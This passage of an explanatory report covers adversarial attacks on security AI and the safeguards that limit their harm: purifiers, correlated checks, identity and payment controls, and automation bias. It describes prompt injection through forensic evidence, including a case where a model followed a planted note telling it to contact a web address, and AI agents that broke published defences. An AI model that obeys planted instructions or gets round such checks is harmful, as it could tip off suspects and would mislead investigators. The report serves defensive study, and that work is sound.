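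Some newer defences, called purifiers, try to clean a picture before the model classifies it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that a standard attack, projected gradient descent, succeeded only 25.7% of the time on average against a group of purifiers. But an adaptive attack built against one purifier also worked against others, while changing pixel values by at most 4/255. An operator who replaced one purifier with another might therefore gain little.

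*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at web pages. On altered pages from online shops, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker did. With added noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 cases, and the lower figures count the worst of three attacks on each page, so some of the drop comes from giving the attacker more attempts.

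Researchers tend to pick defences they think they can break, so these studies don't show that every defence fails. But adaptive attacks are getting easier to carry out. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break published defences without help. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simplified, exercise-like ones. The other 63% of real defences may not be robust, since the agents may just have had trouble with messy research code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences and the later Opus 4 broke 30%, so current models would probably break more.

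### What a convincing test reports

A checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 asks for adaptive attacks, several different kinds of attack, and evidence that each attack ran long enough. Tekeste and colleagues add that researchers should report accuracy with and without attacks, and how many queries and how much computation the attacker used. For a security system, a convincing report would include at least the following:

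- What the attacker knows and may change, and by how much. If the attack changes only features, the researchers should say whether a working file, flow or object could have those features.
- The detection rate and false-positive rate without an attack, next to those of a comparable ordinary model. Otherwise an operator can't tell what the robustness costs.
- Results against an attacker who knows the defence, including any cleaning step, random noise or rule for combining models.
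- Results for each attack separately, with at least one that doesn't use gradients. Alatawi's adversarially trained ensemble reduced seven attacks to zero, but the eighth still succeeded 27% of the time, which the 3% average hides.
- Evidence that the attack was strong enough. Accuracy should level off as the attack takes more steps, and should drop to about zero if the attacker can change the input without limit. If it doesn't, the attack probably got stuck.
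- Repeated trials for defences that use randomness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which tests one such defence, also tries examples made against a different model, and warns that stronger adaptive attacks might lower its accuracy further.

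## What can limit the harm when a model is fooled?

Hardening makes a model more difficult to fool but doesn't stop every attack, so operators also need ways to limit the damage. Many of these add another check that may catch what the model missed. The added check helps less if it tends to miss the same attacks as the model.

### When two checks miss the same attack

Suppose a network detector misses 5% of attacks, and so does a program that watches individual computers. If their misses are independent, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of attacks get past both. But if the second program misses 60% of the attacks that got past the network detector, 5% × 60% = 3% get past both. That is still better than the 5% either would miss alone, but twelve times the rate expected from independent misses.

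Two checks can miss the same attacks more often than their separate miss rates suggest, even if the two products have nothing in common. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to detect, and each check misses half of the hard attacks at random and none of the easy ones. Each check then misses 5% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks get past both checks, which is 2.5% of all attacks, or ten times the 0.25% you would get by multiplying the two miss rates.

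Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a general formula for AI that writes software and AI that checks it, and the same arithmetic works for two detectors. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that each detector misses attack x,

P(both miss) = E[a(x)] · E[b(x)] + Cov(a(x), b(x))

E is the average over all attacks. The covariance, Cov, is positive when both detectors tend to miss the same attacks. In the example with hard and easy attacks, the product is 0.25% and the covariance adds 2.25 percentage points.

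Ghanem proposes dividing the actual rate at which both checks miss an attack by the rate expected if their misses were independent. This ratio is 1 for independent checks, 10 for the hard and easy attacks, and 12 for the first example. An operator can estimate the ratio by running the same test attacks past both checks, and should repeat the test after either check changes.

An attacker who finds one attack that works can reuse it and succeed more often than these averages. This is also true of a single detector, but an attack that beats both checks is harder to find.

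The extra check also adds false alarms. If each check flags 0.1% of harmless flows on the network with 10 million flows, analysts may have to open nearly 20,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. Requiring both checks to agree would reduce false alarms, but the company would miss every attack that either check misses. With the correlated checks, it would miss 5% + 5% − 3% = 7% of attacks, compared with 5% for one check alone.

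### What makes checks fail together

In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification do not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI, reports that 24 of the original programs had faults and that their failures coincided far more often than chance would explain. People with similar training had made similar mistakes.

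Extra versions of a program can still help. Ghanem describes a replication with 48 programs written by AI agents. The programs had many failures in common, but a majority vote among three cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes if they were trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found on three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes, and that this affects models used to judge other models. A company that uses one leading model to check another's verdicts may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

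Copies of the same model add even less. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often copies of a language model made the same forecasting errors. The number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ten copies and a correlation of about 0.68, the result is 1.4. The ten together were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one alone, at 70.2%. Forecasting isn't malware detection, but a security team that asks the same model ten times has the same problem.

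Security products may also share a supplier. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 antivirus products in its data that used BitDefender's engine to some degree, often alongside their own technology. *ClarAVy* (2025), a tool that combines antivirus labels, therefore counts matching labels from related products as one vote. A company that buys two antivirus products for safety should check which engines each one uses.

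Different sensors can fail together too. Many self-driving cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, partly on the assumption that an attacker can't fool both at once. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, designed 3D-printed objects that fooled both, with a success rate above 90%. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, warns that the software that combines the readings adds weaknesses that researchers have barely explored. Lidar reliably helps when it is too dark for a camera, but it may not stop an attacker who has planned for both sensors.

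Jagtiani and colleagues suggest that banks slow a payment and ask a person when two models disagree. This works when an attacker fools only one model, but if the attacker fools both, the models agree and the payment goes through.

### Intrusions and malware

Handwritten rules don't share the blind spots a model gets from its training data, but they cover only what their writers thought of. Such rules still worked on the Hades packages, according to the analysis quoted by Schneier on Security.

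Behavioural monitoring tracks what a program does once it runs. Ransomware can disguise its file, but it still has to encrypt the victim's data. A monitor can stop a program that suddenly rewrites hundreds of documents, though by then some are lost. It may also flag a backup program for similar behaviour.

Rules add less protection if they get their information from the model. Choi (2026) tested this in *MARS* with six language models and 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. In one setup, the model gave a verdict directly. In the other, it listed claims about the program, which fixed rules turned into a score. Each claim contributed its weight multiplied by a severity number. For example, a sign that the program tries to survive a restart had a weight of 2.0, and a sign that it was harmless, such as a known publisher, had −1.5.

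The direct verdicts were more accurate than the rules for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. The rules also lost more detections when the researcher removed telltale details from the evidence. With the rules, however, an analyst could see how each claim affected the score and change the rules without running the model again. But the rules are not an independent check, because a false product description that fools the model could count in the score as a sign of a known publisher.

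Operators can also give outsiders less feedback. A service can withhold scores and reasons, limit repeated attempts, and delay some verdicts so that an attacker can't tell which change worked. The evidence that this helps is indirect. NetMasquerade learned from which packets got through, and Skylight found its Cylance bypass by reading scores, so both attacks would have been harder without that information. But an honest customer whose application fails won't know what to correct, and a delayed block lets an attack run for longer. Withholding feedback also does little to protect a product that attackers can buy and test themselves.

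Fetterman recommends that language models treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. A tool can support this by marking everything from the file as untrusted before the model reads it. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, cite a 2024 test in which marking cut the success rate of injected instructions from over 50% to below 2%. But the researchers who ran the test warned that an attacker who knows a fixed marking scheme can imitate it.

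Marking doesn't protect against false claims, because they contain no instructions that the model could ignore. Breitinger and colleagues put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a test disk, with a note that said they showed triceratopses. A small language model that could read only text reported that the disk contained no pictures of rhinos. Independent evidence can help, but not always. When the researchers tried two models that could see the photographs, the trick stopped working on one of them. False claims don't always work, either. In a 2026 study that Breitinger and colleagues cite, comments saying that code had already passed an audit made no significant difference to the verdicts of eight models.

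In another run, a note on the disk contained an instruction to contact a web address. Doing so could have warned a suspect that investigators had the disk. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible attack, but the model contacted the address anyway. Cutting off its network access would have prevented this. Such limits reduce what a fooled model can do, but they don't correct its conclusions. These were single runs with a small model, and the attacks worked less often on larger ones.

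ESET recommends that no language model should decide alone that code is safe, and that a missing answer should trigger further checks. ESET doesn't report testing either rule. If every refusal goes to a person, attackers can provoke refusals on purpose to fill the review queue.

### Identity checks and payments

A bank's face matcher, liveness test and deepfake detector usually analyse the same video, so an attacker who replaces the camera's output changes the input to all three. The bank therefore also needs to check where the video came from. Its app can look for virtual cameras and modified phones, as NIST requires, but strict checks also shut out honest customers with old or altered phones.

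Varying the challenges stops simple recordings, but a live face swap can respond to them unless it glitches, as the suspect's did in Spain. Varying them can also make real customers fail more often, which was the weakness of the active liveness test that stopped every attack in the Department of Homeland Security's rally.

A second factor that isn't biometric, such as a security key or the bank's app on a registered phone, forces an impostor to steal a device as well as imitate the customer. This works better for existing customers than for new ones, who have no registered phone yet. The bank could mail a code to the address that official records list for a new applicant, but that takes days and excludes people who have just moved. Codes also fail if a fraudster persuades the customer to read them out.

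Legitimate users also need another way to get access when a system wrongly rejects them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that when many organisations use similar models, trying another one protects a wrongly rejected person much less than it seems to. If five banks use the same face matcher, someone it can't recognise may fail at all five. Going to a branch or a trained member of staff can help, provided the staff don't simply repeat the software's decision.

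For payments, the most important rule is to call back on a number already on file, because a number in the suspicious email may lead to the fraudster. Jagtiani and colleagues propose a call for any payment over $500,000, and a second approver if the recipient's bank details change. They estimate that a call-back adds about three minutes to a suspicious payment. A company that flags 200 payments a month would spend ten hours a month on calls, which is worthwhile if they prevent even one large fraud every few years.

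Jagtiani and colleagues expect some legitimate large payments that used to clear in a few minutes to take 15 to 20 minutes. They also say that banks that build AI into real-time fraud checks often spend 10% to 15% more on fraud operations in the first six to 12 months.

Their evidence that these measures work is weaker than their estimates of the cost. The bank in their main example is hypothetical. They credit earlier intervention by British banks for the fall in push payment fraud in 2024, but it's impossible to tell from a national total how much call-backs contributed. The best argument for call-backs may be the Arup case, in which the employee discovered the fraud by speaking to head office. Requiring that call before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

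Two-person approval works only if the approvers check separately. If both join the same fake video meeting, the fraudster can fool them with one recording. The second approver should contact the executive through another channel rather than rely on a colleague's assurance that the call looked real.

Jagtiani and colleagues recommend that companies test these rules with drills that use synthetic voices and video, to see whether staff call back even when a senior executive seems to be in a hurry. They recommend repeating the drill within 30 days if staff fail to call. A company would learn more from the share of staff who call back than from knowing it has a policy.

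### Military targets

An army can check a camera's picture against radar or another sensor that a painted pattern doesn't affect. But more sensors would not have corrected an outdated record of who used a building, which was the reported problem at Minab. The useful independent evidence there was the analyst's note and newer satellite pictures.

Armed forces keep no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Such a list can catch a targeting error only if it is current and doesn't copy its entries from the database that contains the error. Armed forces could also block any strike that relies on an old database entry until somebody renews the entry. This would be a stronger safeguard than a warning, which officers can dismiss, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

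The drawback of re-verifying targets is the time it takes. If each check took half an hour, the 5,500 targets that US forces hit in the 12 days to 11 March would have needed 2,750 hours, or about 19 people working 12-hour shifts every day. The half hour is a guess, and difficult sites would take longer, but the task looks possible for a large military. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team could not have done it, because it had shrunk to one person.

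Some actions need less review than others. Ghanem, writing about computer security, suggests that people approve in advance a set of actions that software may take immediately, mainly ones that they can reverse. Disconnecting a laptop that seems to be leaking data fits this description because an employee can reconnect it an hour later, but a missile strike can't be undone.

An abort rule should specify beforehand what would stop a strike, such as children in a courtyard, and who can stop it without asking for permission. Somebody must also keep watching the site and be able to call off or divert the weapon. Like the recommendations for expiry dates and re-verification, this one follows from the reported failures. Armed forces haven't published tests showing how many wrong strikes such rules prevent.

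### A reviewer who defers to the machine

All these safeguards eventually rely on people, who may accept whatever the system recommends, a tendency researchers call automation bias. If a system makes 100 wrong recommendations and its reviewer accepts 90 of them, the review prevents only 10 errors.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated young people from an earlier experiment in nine countries, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

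The table covers the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see everything they needed.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting the AI's right answer, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

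The cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this, but the cadets also did better in the practice rounds and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

The 45% of trials in the last row probably include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues read the row as showing that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the AI was right in only about half of these trials, so their reading would mean that people rejected about nine in ten of its right answers.

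The experiment may also understate automation bias, because everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, whereas people reviewing real targets or alerts often see the system's recommendation first. Ghanem cites research showing that people rely on a system less when they must form their own judgement first, and argues that a reviewer who has already read the verdict is no longer an independent check. Asking reviewers to judge first is therefore one of the few changes to human review with experimental support, though it takes longer.

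Better models can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 500 correct alerts has little reason to study the next one closely. Ghanem recommends planting known errors to keep reviewers alert and to measure how many they catch. If the reviewers are approving targets, this would need a reliable way to keep the planted errors from reaching the weapons.

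Distrusting a correct system can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

A reviewer also needs to see the original evidence. An analyst who reads only a language model's summary of a disk can't notice that a photograph on it shows a rhinoceros. Breitinger and colleagues call such differences between what people, models and ordinary tools can detect a "perception gap", and advise treating the model's output as a hypothesis to verify.

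### Flaws that a patch may not fix

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they can usually tell the maker privately, wait for a patch and then publish. Flaws in models are often harder to fix, so Musser and colleagues expect operators to reduce the risk from a flaw more often than remove it. For example, a bank might have staff review certain applications until it has a better detector, or turn off one feature.

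Most participants in a 2022 workshop thought that the existing systems for numbering software flaws, rating their severity and coordinating disclosure could handle many AI vulnerabilities. The Cylance bypass partly supports this view, since it led to a public notice and a quick patch. But patching a model may only stop the published example from working, so operators need to repeat old attacks after every update.

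Vulnerabilities can also be hard to define. Musser and colleagues cite sunglasses, which make a face harder to recognise whether or not the wearer means to fool anyone. A security team could spend months on reports that describe only the ordinary limits of its model.

According to Musser and colleagues, organisations that noticed attacks on their models in 2023 had few trusted places to report them, and public databases depended mostly on news reports. Sharing reports helps because an attack on one company's model may work on another's. But publishing an attack in full is riskier than publishing a software flaw that has been patched, because the attack may keep working for years. Most participants in Musser and colleagues' workshop favoured telling people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them, and many stressed that this shouldn't mean publishing every flaw.

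The law may discourage reporting too. Musser and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the main US anti-hacking law covers some attacks on AI, and that some fear it could be used against researchers who test systems in good faith. A company can reduce that risk by publishing rules that authorise such tests.

A useful incident report would give the model's version and threshold, the system's input and output, and what people did next. It would also state whether someone caused the error deliberately, or that nobody knows. If a school reports only that "AI mistook a snack for a gun", the supplier may retrain its model, when the more urgent fix is to make sure the principal is told when security staff cancel an alert.
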